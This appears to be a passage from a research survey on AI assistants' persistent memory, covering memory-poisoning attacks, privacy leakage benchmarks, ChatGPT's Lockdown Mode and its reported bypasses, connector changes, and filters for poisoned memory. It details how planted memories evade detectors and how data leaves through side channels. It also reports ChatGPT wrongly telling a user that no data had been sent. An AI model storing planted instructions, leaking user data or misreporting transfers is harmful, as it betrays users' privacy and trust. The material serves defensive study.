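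The new attack addresses each of these problems. It puts the trigger and the false content into one statement in which each depends on the other, so the extraction model tends to keep them together. It makes the trigger resemble a proper name, because models usually preserve names when rewriting text. It also selects the trigger so that texts containing it get similar vectors, far from those of ordinary memories, which helps a similarity search find the planted entry. The researchers tested the attack on three selective systems and on agents for personal, medical and financial questions. Each agent's memory started with 2,000 harmless entries, to which they added one poisoned entry. The attack succeeded in 77–95% of requests that contained the trigger. When the researchers joined the same trigger to the false content without the linking statement, success with Mem0 fell to zero.

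Further processing did not reliably remove the false entry. When the researchers had another model paraphrase every memory before storage and every request before retrieval, the attack still succeeded in 77–89% of cases. They also let a memory system consolidate its entries over 40 rounds of harmless conversation, after which the attack succeeded 92% of the time. The agent's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 93% after ten rounds to 81% after 40. The repeated summarising had damaged genuine memories more than the planted one.

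These rates apply only to requests that contain the trigger, and the attacker has to get the trigger into the request. The researchers suggest hiding it in a page or document that the user will ask about, or using a workplace assistant whose memory several people share. In the tests, they planted the false memory by talking to the agent, which is more access than MemoryDojo's attacker has. The results show that an attacker who prepares for a selective memory can defeat it, but not how often an outsider could do so through a single web page.

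Selection worked much better when a more cautious model chose what to store. In a test on Hermes, where the same model writes the memories and answers the user, the attack presented a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference. It succeeded in 96% of cases with GPT-4o and 71% with GPT-5.4, but in only 12% with Claude Opus 4.6, which stored the content in 20% of cases. In the earlier tests, where separate software wrote the memories and Claude only used them, the attack succeeded in 88%. The tests used different memory software, so the model's role may not account for the whole difference. But they suggest that a careful model protects its user mainly when it decides what to store, and that much of this protection is lost if the developer has a cheaper model decide instead.

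## Private details that stored memory reveals in the wrong setting

Stored memory can harm a user even when every entry is true and no attacker is involved. An assistant that remembers a user's illness, debts and divorce may have all three in its context when it writes to the user's landlord, and may mention details the landlord has no reason to know.

### Contextual integrity

Researchers often judge such disclosures by contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, each social setting has norms about who may share what information with whom, and on what terms. A disclosure violates privacy when it breaks the norms of its setting.

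Suppose an employee has told an assistant that she has epilepsy. If she asks it to write to her doctor about side effects, the message has to mention the diagnosis. If she asks for a letter requesting no more night shifts, her employer needs to know that there is a medical reason, but probably not the name of her drug or the date of her last seizure. A letter asking for a pay rise shouldn't mention her epilepsy. The assistant therefore has to consider both the recipient and the purpose of each message. A filter that removed all health information would ruin the letter to the doctor, and one that allowed health information in any letter to her employer could let her epilepsy into the pay request.

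### How CIMemories tests this

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) based the *CIMemories* benchmark on the theory. They generated ten fictional users, each with about 147 personal details in areas such as finance, health, housing and relationships. They also wrote 49 tasks, each with a purpose and a recipient, such as applying to a loan officer for a bank loan. The model received all of a user's memories and one task, and had to write a message to the recipient.

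GPT-5 labelled each pair of a detail and a task because there were too many to label by hand. It played three people with different attitudes to privacy: one who distrusts organisations, one who weighs costs against benefits, and one who is largely unconcerned. The researchers kept a label only if all three roles agreed in all ten repetitions, and they did not score the other pairs. On average, this left about 7 details that a message needed and 84 that it should leave out.

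DeepSeek-R1 then judged which details each message revealed, counting only those stated in full.

The main measure, violation, is the share of details that the model reveals at least once where it shouldn't. Let T(a) be the tasks in which detail a should stay private, and let the model write n messages for each task. R is 1 if message i for task t reveals the detail and 0 if it doesn't:

Violation@n = average over a of [ max over t in T(a) and i ≤ n of R(a, t, i) ]

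The benchmark counts a detail as violated if even one message discloses it improperly. It also measures completeness, the average share of the necessary details that a message includes. It needs both measures because a model that wrote nothing would have no violations.

These were the results for models available in 2025, with five messages per task:

| Model | Violation | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
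| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o had the fewest violations but also left out the most necessary information. The trade-off isn't strict, since GPT-5 did better than Mistral-7B on both measures. But the trade-off was harder to avoid by changing the instructions. When told to put privacy first, GPT-5 revealed less of everything, including what the recipient needed. A version of Qwen-3 30B that reasons before answering had fewer violations than the ordinary version, and its answers were nearly as complete.

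The models often chose the right subject but included too much of it. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 gave 81.7% of the necessary financial details but also revealed 14.3% of the financial details it should have withheld. Other disclosures had little connection with the task. One message gave a benefits coordinator the case number of the user's divorce, and another told emergency room staff about a withheld bonus. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may reward a model for sharing everything it has. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) gives some support for this, using CIMemories to show that further training for helpfulness can make a model worse at separating necessary from inappropriate details.

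### Small risks that add up

The more often someone uses an assistant, the more chances it has to reveal a true detail, just as a planted memory has more chances to take effect. If each message carries an independent 1% risk, the risk over 40 messages is about 33%.

When GPT-5 wrote one message per task, it had improperly revealed 0.1% of the private details after one task and 9.6% after 40. When it wrote five messages per task, the share after 40 tasks rose to 25.1%. That share would have stayed at 9.6% if the same details had leaked every time, and would have reached about 40% (1 − 0.904⁵) if every detail had faced the same independent risk in each round. The actual result lies in between, so some details were more likely to leak than others, but which ones leaked also depended on chance.

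The risk also grows as an assistant stores more memories. In a test with five of the fictional users, the researchers kept the number of necessary details constant and gradually added inappropriate ones. GPT-5's violations rose steadily while its completeness stayed the same. The extra memories did not help with those tasks, although they might have helped with others.

### Results on 2026 models

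Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, ran CIMemories on newer models in June. GPT-5.5 had a violation rate of 2.6% and a completeness of 46.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 16.7% and 60.1%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, because Tamber and colleagues used a different judge and had GPT-5.5 produce new labels, as the original ones were not public. Being tested against its own labels gave GPT-5.5 an advantage. But Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had a violation rate of 44.7% on the same test, so a lenient test alone probably doesn't explain the low rates for the newest models.

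A judge that looks only for explicit statements can also miss private details that a recipient could infer. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, trained a classifier to infer facts about users, such as health conditions, from routine messages by Claude Opus 4.6. At the same low false-alarm rate, the classifier found 14.0% of the facts and a judge that read the text found 8.2%. *InferPriv* (2026) likewise found that recipients could infer private details much more often than assistants stated them. Instructions to protect privacy reduced this leakage but did not eliminate it.

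Some facts become sensitive only in combination. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. A later session includes a public directory that lists the code under a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together, these details show where and when the user is receiving counselling. The researchers wrote 288 such cases and ran them with six memory systems and one small model, Qwen3.5-9B. In 5.9–13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, the model stated the full connection in at least two of three answers to a task that didn't require it. Checking each entry as it is saved could not catch this, because no single entry is sensitive.

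The problem also occurs in real products. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave Gemini access to email and found that it sent outsiders personal details it could only have taken from memory. Gemini disclosed the tested detail in 31.9% of attempts, and it disclosed 59 of the 83 details at least once. The disclosed details included a home address and a miscarriage, although Gemini mostly protected identifiers such as passport numbers. The prompts were designed to elicit these disclosures, so the result doesn't show how often Gemini would make them in ordinary correspondence.

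### Whether people agree on what to share

These tests depend on judgments about what is appropriate to share, and people disagree about that. One job applicant might mention depression to explain a gap in employment, while another never would. To account for this, CIMemories scores only unanimous labels, but one model played all three people giving the labels, so its agreement with itself is weak evidence that real people would agree.

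Tamber and colleagues give examples of doubtful labels from their rerun. GPT-5.5 labeled it necessary for an employee to mention recovery from addiction when explaining changes in productivity at a performance review, and for an applicant to tell an admissions committee about therapy. An assistant that sensibly left these details out would get a lower completeness score.

In one study, 599 people judged whether messages written by AI agents leaked sensitive information. Two people judging the same message agreed 78.4% of the time (a chance-corrected kappa of 0.56). People therefore share many norms, but a benchmark with a single correct answer for every case will sometimes mark a reasonable choice as wrong. Small differences between models on such a benchmark mean little.

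But the objection doesn't excuse the worst results. Few people would want the benefits office to have their divorce case number, and no common view of privacy explains why a model should reveal a detail in one message and withhold it in another written for the same request. Where norms do differ, the assistant could ask the user or show a draft before sending it, since the user can easily add a missing detail later but can't take back one that the recipient has read.

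### True memories in unrelated conversations

Memory can also distort replies that only the user reads. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with a list of memories in the system prompt. In 200 cases, the memories came from a different part of the user's life and had no bearing on the question. In another 200, they recorded the user's beliefs or identity, and the question called for an objective answer. A further 100 cases checked whether the model used helpful memories.

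The researchers had each model answer every question in the first two groups three times and counted a failure if any answer was clearly affected. The median failure rate was 53% for unrelated memories and 97.8% for beliefs. For example, an assistant that remembers a user's belief in a certain investment could endorse that investment when the user asks a neutral question about savings. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users.

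These rates describe difficult cases, because the researchers used a search procedure that favoured combinations of memories and questions on which models failed. When they randomly swapped memories between the cases with unrelated memories, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. True memories, like planted ones, thus have the most influence when something in the request seems to connect with them.

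Models that ignored irrelevant memories didn't always use relevant ones well. GPT-5.2 failed in only 4% of the cases with unrelated memories, but failed to make full use of helpful memories in 23% of cases. The corresponding rates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 18% and 2%. Across all 18 models the two abilities were only weakly related, which suggests that developers could improve one without weakening the other.

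### Drawing out stored records by asking

An attacker may also want to read what an agent has stored in memory. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang et al., 2025) studied agents that save past requests with their solutions and retrieve similar ones as examples for new tasks. The attacker could only send requests to the agent and knew little beyond its general purpose. The requests asked the agent to return the retrieved examples through its normal output, which for a shopping agent could mean entering them in a website's search box.

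Researchers tested an agent that helps clinicians query health records and another that shops online. Both used GPT-4o and stored 200 past requests. With 30 attacking requests, they extracted 50 of the stored requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. More than 80% of the attacking requests returned every record the agent had retrieved. Different attacking requests often retrieved the same records, which was the main limit on how many the researchers could extract. An attacker who knew how the agent measured similarity between requests could vary the attacking requests to reach more records.

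When the health agent's memory grew from 50 records to 500, the attacker extracted more records (59, up from 31) but a smaller share of the total (12%, down from 62%).

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack assumes all users share one memory. This could be true of a company's internal assistant, but an outsider can't normally send requests to somebody else's personal account. Giving each user a separate memory would block this form of the attack but would not protect a user whose agent relies on a hostile outside tool. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) found that even with separate memories, such a tool could extract up to 47% of an agent's stored records after 20 user requests had triggered it.

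### Deletion, separation and storing less

Deleting a detail should remove it from all later conversations, but users first have to know that the assistant has it. In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues gave fictional personal details to free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. After ordinary conversations, ChatGPT's memory page listed 39.8% of the details, but direct questions about each one revealed 71.1%. Gemini and Copilot listed none of the details but revealed 30.1% and 34.9% when asked directly.

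The researchers then deleted the saved memories as well as the chats, waited 48 hours and asked again. The table shows the share of answers that disclosed the right detail, first with only the chats deleted and then with both deleted. The last column covers cases where the user had pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this", which made the assistants store more.

| Assistant | After ordinary conversations | After pasted text |
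|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% → 26.7% | 45.5% → 28.3% |
| Gemini | 10.3% → 0.0% | 21.4% → 7.9% |
| Copilot | 24.8% → 23.8% | 33.3% → 1.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% → 0.6% | 19.4% → 5.0% |

Deletion worked well on Claude, but on ChatGPT most of the disclosures remained. Copilot's results differed so much between the two tests that a user could not rely on either. The researchers chose unusual values that would be hard to guess, although a model could still guess an answer with few possibilities, such as relationship status. The companies may also have completed some deletions after the 48 hours. Even complete deletion can't recall an email that the assistant has already sent, and a user who has to erase everything to be sure of removing one memory also loses the useful ones.

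A temporary chat isn't saved to the assistant's memory, so the user doesn't have to delete memories of it later. If the chat also starts without stored memories, the assistant can't reveal them in it. The company may still keep a copy of the conversation for a time. The user also loses continuity, which can make the assistant less helpful. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a model without any history refused all or part of 53.1% of requests, compared with 5.6–10.0% when it had retrieved memories. Its average helpfulness score fell from about 1.7 to 0.9 out of 3 without history. The tasks followed on from earlier sessions, so the loss would be smaller for a self-contained question.

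Separate memories for each project can keep a divorce out of work correspondence while preserving continuity within each project. They would also prevent some of the combinations that Yang and colleagues studied, if the pieces were in different projects. They would not have helped GPT-5 with the financial aid office, where the necessary and the inappropriate details were both financial. Separation can also keep the assistant from using a memory it needs, such as a food allergy recorded in a family project when it books a business dinner. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that a memory can also lose its meaning if the software separates it from an earlier entry that explains who it is about.

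Storing less reduces what any failure can reveal, but what is stored matters more than how much. In Jarin and colleagues' test, Claude stored only 31.3% of the details after ordinary conversations, the lowest share of the five products, but these included every financial detail. A developer can also store everything but give the model only some of it. In PersistBench, a strict similarity filter cut failures with unrelated memories from 50% to zero, but the models then failed to make full use of helpful memories in 97% of cases, up from 20%. Having another model choose the memories was a better compromise, cutting failures with unrelated memories from 50% to 31% while raising failures to use helpful ones from 19% to 27%. This approach made almost no difference to sycophancy, probably because a user's belief about a subject looks relevant to a question on that subject.

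## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode: blocking the way out

Storing less and separating projects limit what an assistant can reveal. A developer can also limit where the data can go. OpenAI does this with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that it announced for organisations in February 2026 and began opening to personal accounts on 4 June. The mode restricts the outgoing requests that planted instructions would need to send private data to an attacker, which removes the third ingredient of Willison's lethal trifecta. It doesn't stop ChatGPT from reading those instructions.

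### What the mode restricts

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the restrictions as deterministic, meaning the software applies them the same way every time, whatever the model has read. OpenAI's earlier link checks examined one address at a time, whereas Lockdown Mode removes most features that make outgoing requests. The table is based on OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*.

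| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, so results may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web, but users can still upload and generate them |
| Deep research (long automated research reports) | Off |
| Agent mode (carrying out tasks on websites) | Off |
| Canvas (a workspace for text and code) | Code cannot access the network |
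| Files | ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, but can analyse uploaded ones |
| Apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes to outside services where these conflict with the mode's protections |
| Apps in managed workspaces | Whatever the administrator allows |
| Memory, file uploads, shared conversations | No change |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent | No change |

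The restriction on browsing is stricter than any check on links, because when ChatGPT reads a copy that OpenAI already holds, the site's owner receives no request. This should close the small leak that remained in OpenAI's index of public addresses.

Codex has separate network settings, where a developer can list the sites Codex may contact and the types of request it may make. Turning on Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT therefore gives a programmer no extra protection when Codex reads a web page and works on private code.

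OpenAI also introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for some features of ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas browser. A developer who gives Codex network access, for example, sees the label with an explanation of the risks and of when such access is appropriate. The user still decides whether to use the feature, because the label does not block it. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it judges that its safeguards have made the feature safe enough for general use, but gives no threshold or test. A missing label could therefore mean that OpenAI has reduced the risk, or that it never labelled the feature.

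### What happens to a planted memory

Suppose the workshop's owner turns on Lockdown Mode and uploads a supplier's document that plants a preference for sending copies of invoices to an outside address. ChatGPT can still save the preference, retrieve it three weeks later and try to follow it. The attack should fail at the last stage, because ChatGPT has no permitted way to send the invoices.

Suppose the document instead contains a false claim that the supplier has changed its bank account, and ChatGPT saves the new account number. When the owner later asks where to send a payment, ChatGPT gives the attacker's number, and the owner makes the transfer at the bank. Lockdown Mode has no effect on this attack because ChatGPT sends information only to its user. OpenAI acknowledges that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file or a stored web page could still cause a wrong answer.

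The difference can be expressed with the earlier product of storage, retrieval and use. If each stage succeeds 80% of the time, the false account number reaches the owner in about half of all attempts. A theft also needs an open exit, which adds a fourth factor. If that exit were open 5% of the time, the theft would succeed in only about 2.6% of attempts:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05 ≈ 0.026

An attacker who knows of a gap in the software can use it repeatedly until OpenAI closes it, so the 5% is better understood as the chance that an attacker has found one.

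If Lockdown Mode had existed earlier, it would have prevented much of the harm from the attacks on ChatGPT's memory. It restricts the images that SpAIware relied on and, on personal accounts, the live access that ZombieAgent needed. But it would not have stopped Radware's researchers from altering a stored medical history through a shared file.

### Why a trusted app can still expose data

Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn off all apps (OpenAI's current name for connectors) in managed workspaces, because many companies rely on them. Administrators choose which apps their staff can use and which actions each app can perform, and OpenAI provides a ranking to help them decide.

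OpenAI recommends that people in Lockdown Mode avoid two high-risk kinds of access. One is any access to an untrusted app, even if ChatGPT only reads from it. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but reading from an app also involves sending it information. To search an outside service, ChatGPT has to send it search terms, and planted text could make ChatGPT include private details in them.

The other is a write action in a trusted app, such as posting a message or editing a file, when the administrator can't be sure that an attacker won't see the result. Suppose the workshop shares a folder with its supplier through a well-known storage service. A planted instruction makes ChatGPT copy the customer list into that folder, and the supplier opens it. The data has reached an outsider, even though the storage service worked properly and ChatGPT contacted only an approved company.

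Write actions with limited visibility are medium risk if only trusted people can see the result. This is hard to check in advance, because the same action, such as adding a comment, can be private on a company's internal document and public on an open software project. An administrator who allows ChatGPT to add comments may not know where it will post them, and somebody can later share an internal document outside the company.

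Reading from a trusted app is also medium risk, though less risky than writing to one. Data is less likely to leave through a read, but a read can supply the data that an attacker wants to send out by another route. Searches of an administrator-managed index are at the same level. They reduce live requests to the outside service but can still expose sensitive material. The ranking has no low-risk level.

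Ranking actions one at a time can also understate the danger of combining them. A connection that reads the mailbox and one that writes to a shared folder might each seem acceptable, but together they provide access to private data and a way to send it out. OpenAI lists "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" among the risks that remain when Lockdown Mode is on.

### Approving a connector that later changes

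Even if an administrator ranks a connector carefully, the ranking may soon be out of date. *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, by the security company PromptArmor, reports that 931 of the 2,517 connectors it tracked (37%) changed in some way between mid-May and the end of June 2026.

PromptArmor's figure includes rewritten descriptions and new tools as well as new permissions, but some coverage described it as a change in permissions. According to the headline of a Russian news report from July, Antipov (2026), in *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?*, the access rights of a third of the connectors had changed. PromptArmor counted 86 new permission scopes, the categories of access that a connector requests from the service behind it. Even if each scope belonged to a different connector, only 3.4% of connectors would be affected. The true share is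 probably lower, since Slack's connector alone went from 1 scope to 34. Another 21 connectors that could originally only read gained tools to create, edit or delete content.

The 37% may still understate how often a connector changes over a full six weeks. The two directories together listed 1,442 connectors at the start, so many of the 2,517 must have appeared partway through and had less time to change.

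After a company has approved a connector, changes to its tools can matter just as much as changes to its permissions. PromptArmor counted 1,686 new tools in existing connectors and 1,127 rewritten tool descriptions. The model uses these descriptions to decide when to call a tool, so a new description can change the assistant's behaviour even if its permissions stay the same. Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24, the number that could write rose from 3 to 10, and four tools carried a warning that they were destructive, where none had before.

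The Dropbox connector also began adding its own instructions to the model's context, as did 282 others, after ChatGPT introduced a field for them. One company's connector tells the assistant to submit feedback whenever a tool gives poor results. PromptArmor points out that this feedback could include sensitive data from the user's work. The instruction may well be an honest attempt to improve the product, but users who approved the connector before the company added the instruction never agreed to it.

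A single approval can also cover companies the user has not considered. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* found that 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appeared to call a second AI service. In Antipov's example, a user searches for a meeting in Zoom, and Zoom may pass the search to outside models. Anthropic warns customers that connected services process data on their own systems and under their own rules.

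These changes are especially problematic when an assistant has persistent memory. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to email invoices to an outsider, but the mail connector can only read messages. The instruction fails, and the owner never notices it. If the connector later becomes able to send mail, the same instruction could start to work months after the attacker planted it, without any further action on their part.

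Someone who approves a connector once has therefore judged only the version that existed then. A list of permitted actions would help against new tools, as long as each new tool stayed off until somebody approved it. It would not catch a permitted tool that kept its name but changed its behaviour. PromptArmor found 12 read-only tools that had gained the ability to write, and 664 tools that had changed what information they accept. To catch these changes, the software would have to compare each connector with the approved version and ask for approval again when something important changed.

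PromptArmor sells a service that monitors connectors, so it benefits from concern about such changes. It reports no connector that used a change to steal data, and most of the changes were probably ordinary product development. But they still weaken the approval because, according to PromptArmor, the person who gave it is rarely notified or asked to consent again.

### Exits in the surrounding software

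Lockdown Mode can block only the routes out that OpenAI knows about. Researchers at the security company Check Point found another in the feature that displays web code as a working page inside ChatGPT. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains that ChatGPT runs these previews in a sandbox, where they can't contact outside services without the user's consent. But pop-up windows opened from a preview could escape these limits and send out chat data even with Lockdown Mode on. In the desktop app, this could happen without the user clicking anything.

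The pop-up could also display whatever the attacker wanted, such as a fake ChatGPT update containing malware. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, Check Point advised companies to examine the applications, connectors and other software around a model as well as the model itself. Three other disclosures from 2026 support this advice.

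The first, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), came out in March. ChatGPT can write and run programs in a closed environment, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet connections from this environment, but lookups of website names still got out and could carry data. For the attack to work, the victim had to paste in a malicious prompt or use a customised version of ChatGPT that an attacker had built. In one demonstration, a customised "personal doctor" sent the researchers a patient's name and medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not.

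The model operated as if the environment had no outside connection, so it didn't identify the leak as a transfer that needed the user's approval. This is a good argument for restrictions outside the model, since even a well-behaved model can't refuse a transfer it doesn't detect. But the block on internet connections was such a restriction, and it was incomplete. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem internally, and finished fixing it on 20 February, a week after announcing Lockdown Mode.

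In the September case, private data could reach another ChatGPT account. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that OpenAI kept the closed environments of different accounts apart but let them all use one internal service for installing software. Check Point found that one account could leave text there for another to read. A malicious prompt or shared conversation could make the victim's ChatGPT collect instructions from the service and leave private data there. In the demonstration, the data came from a connected Gmail account.

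Blocking requests that leave OpenAI's network would not have stopped this transfer, because the attacker could collect the data from inside ChatGPT. On a personal account, Lockdown Mode's limits on apps would probably have protected the mailbox, but not necessarily the conversation. OpenAI has since shut down the internal service, according to *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

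*Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes how the October flaw let researchers at the security company Parameter run their own code in a signed-in user's ChatGPT session when the user opened a shared conversation. The attack didn't require anyone to mislead the user's model. The conversation contained a page preview and an interactive graph. The preview was isolated as intended, but the graph had loaded a component into the main page that accepted messages without checking who sent them, so the preview could influence the main page.

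The code could list the victim's conversations and read a private one. It acted as the signed-in user, so it didn't matter how well the model resisted planted instructions. The researchers wrote that they could take any action on the victim's account, which would presumably include changing saved memories or security settings. The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) reports that they told OpenAI on 18 October, and that OpenAI put the flaw in its most serious category and fixed it eight days after the report. The researchers tested the flaw only on accounts set up for the purpose and reported no use by criminals.

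Check Point told The Hacker News that this flaw and the one it had found were different flaws in the same component. OpenAI had fixed the pop-up flaw exactly a month before Parameter reported the other flaw. OpenAI's list of features that Lockdown Mode restricts does not include previews. Turning them off in Lockdown Mode would probably be a simple way to reduce this kind of risk, but people who use ChatGPT to design web pages would lose a useful tool.

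### Whether the protection is worth its cost

Willison (2026) welcomed the mode because its restrictions don't depend on an AI system that an attacker might also mislead. He considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three ingredients to remove without making an assistant far less useful. An assistant that can't contact outside servers can still summarise a contract or draft a reply.

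The bypasses don't refute this argument. All four flaws were specific, and OpenAI could find and fix them for everyone at once. Training a model to resist planted instructions rarely gives such a definite result, as the experiments with adaptive attacks showed. A fixed restriction is still likely to protect confidential data better, provided that OpenAI keeps checking new features for ways data could get out. Even a preview or a graph that seems unrelated to security can create one.

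How much Lockdown Mode limits users depends on their work. A lawyer reviewing uploaded contracts might hardly notice it, but a journalist following the day's news would lose live browsing and deep research, and stored pages could be out of date. Willison quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, who considers the loss worthwhile for people at elevated risk because of who they are or what data they handle. OpenAI gives executives and security teams at prominent organisations as examples, and says most users don't need the mode.

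OpenAI is probably right that few people are worth a targeted attack. But some attacks, such as those Tenable's researchers planted in blog comments and search results, don't select their victims. Willison also points out that the mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined thief. People who never open the security settings keep those defaults, and they may also be the least likely to review ChatGPT's saved memories or question a strange reply.

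OpenAI reduces the inconvenience by letting users on eligible personal and small-business plans turn the mode off for a single chat. This is sensible for someone who needs live search for one question, but persistent memory makes it riskier than it appears. The workshop owner could read the supplier's document with Lockdown Mode on, so that nothing leaks, and then turn the mode off in a new chat to look up a delivery time. The planted preference would still be in memory, and ChatGPT could now send data out. To turn the mode off safely, the owner would first have to check the saved memories, including those from chats with the mode on.

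## Defences that check what enters memory and limit what it can do

Lockdown Mode leaves a planted memory in place, but developers can defend the memory itself in two ways. They can inspect content to try to keep hostile text out of the store. They can also assume that some will get in, and restrict what text from an untrusted source can cause.

### Six ways into memory and four filters

Dash, Ge and colleagues tested whether filters built for prompt injection also catch memory poisoning. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, they divide the attacks into six classes by how the false content gets saved. They ran 3,240 cases on OpenClaw and Hermes, with GPT-OSS-120B as the model, and counted how often the agent stored what the attacker wanted.

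| Attack | How the content gets saved | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | A document tells the agent to remember something | 18.3% | 42.7% |
| Conditional command | The instruction takes effect when the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing | 67.9% | 76.0% |
| Repetition | A claim appears so often that a summary treats it as important | 45.1% | 85.2% |
| Plausible fact | False information fits the agent's rule about what to save | 8.3% | 64.5% |
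| False precedent | A document imitates the record of a past task that went well | 31.7% | 73.3% |
| Inserted skill | A task leads the agent to write a harmful step into a reusable procedure | Not applicable | 58.3% |

Hermes was easier to poison than the other agent in every class that applied to both. It saves more freely, and it condenses its memory when the memory reaches 2,200 characters. An attacker can trigger this with a long document. The gap between the agents was widest for plausible facts. A narrower rule about what to save would therefore prevent many attacks without a detector, but the agent would remember less.

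A filter can recognise the traces that commands and repetition leave, but plausible facts, false precedents and inserted skills look like ordinary content. The next table shows how often four existing filters caught each kind of attack and how often they flagged harmless inputs.

| Filter | Commands and repetition | Ordinary-looking content | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
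| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to look for injected instructions, did best, but it would still have missed more than half of attacks that planted a false fact instead of a command. Dash and colleagues then retrained or adapted three of the filters for memory poisoning. Overall detection changed little, and they conclude that the weakness is structural. This is partly right, since PIGuard still missed more than half of the ordinary-looking content, but its detection rate for that content rose from 18.3% to 46.7%, so filters can improve at detecting false facts.

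### Records that become harmful later

A filter that checks records one at a time has more difficulty when no single record does the harm. *MemPoison*, the benchmark by Gao, Xia and colleagues (unrelated to the attack of the same name), measures this with 1,227 fixed cases at three levels of difficulty. In the simplest cases, one record is false, such as a claim that a company's service has moved to a new web address. In the split cases, the attacker spreads the claim over several records, for example by stating in one that there are two environments, in another that the new one is faster, and in a third what its address is. In the dormant cases, a record has no effect until the user asks for a particular task, such as the month-end report.

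The table shows how often the final answer matched the attacker's aim, averaged over ten models, and how often the models answered correctly when there was no attack.

| Defence | Single record | Split claim | Dormant record | Correct without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check before storage | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Model as judge before storage | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
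| Weighting by source at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Combined defence | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

To confirm that the planted records caused the bad answers, the researchers removed them and ran the request again. For split claims, they also measured whether the records worked together. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the effects of removing each of two records alone, and Δ₁₂ is the effect of removing both, the interaction is:

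Ω = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂

When an attack needs both records, removing either one stops it, so Ω is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 on a scale where 1 means a complete change. When only one record matters, Ω is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The average for split claims was 0.18, so the fragments interacted, but less than in the ideal case. Weighting by source did well against split claims, probably because the attack can fail if even one fragment stays out of the context.

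Gao and colleagues' figures support a milder conclusion than the structural blind spot they describe in filters that act before storage. The consistency check cut the success of single-record attacks by 89%, of dormant records by 64% and of split claims by 56%. The text of a dormant record often names both the condition and the action when the agent saves it, so a model that considers what would happen under that condition can reject the record. Split claims are harder to judge this way, since the last fragment may be a plain fact.

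### Scoring each memory before admission

Torres, Shrestha and Misra designed a filter specifically for memory. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, they first attacked five memory systems with emails and calendar invitations, using four fairly small or older models. The systems stored about 98% of the planted content, and about 60% of the attacks later changed what the agent did. PromptArmor, here running on GPT-5.4-mini, caught 85% of payloads written as orders but only 6% of those written as polite statements of fact. DataFilter caught none of either kind.

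Their defence, AM-Sentry, has three levels of strictness. At the lowest, a language model decides whether a memory would be useful. At the middle level, the model scores four properties from 0 to 1: how useful the content is (u), how reliable it seems (r), how close it is to an instruction (t), and how well identified its origin is (o). Ordinary code combines the scores:

Usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

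Vulnerability = t × (1 − o)

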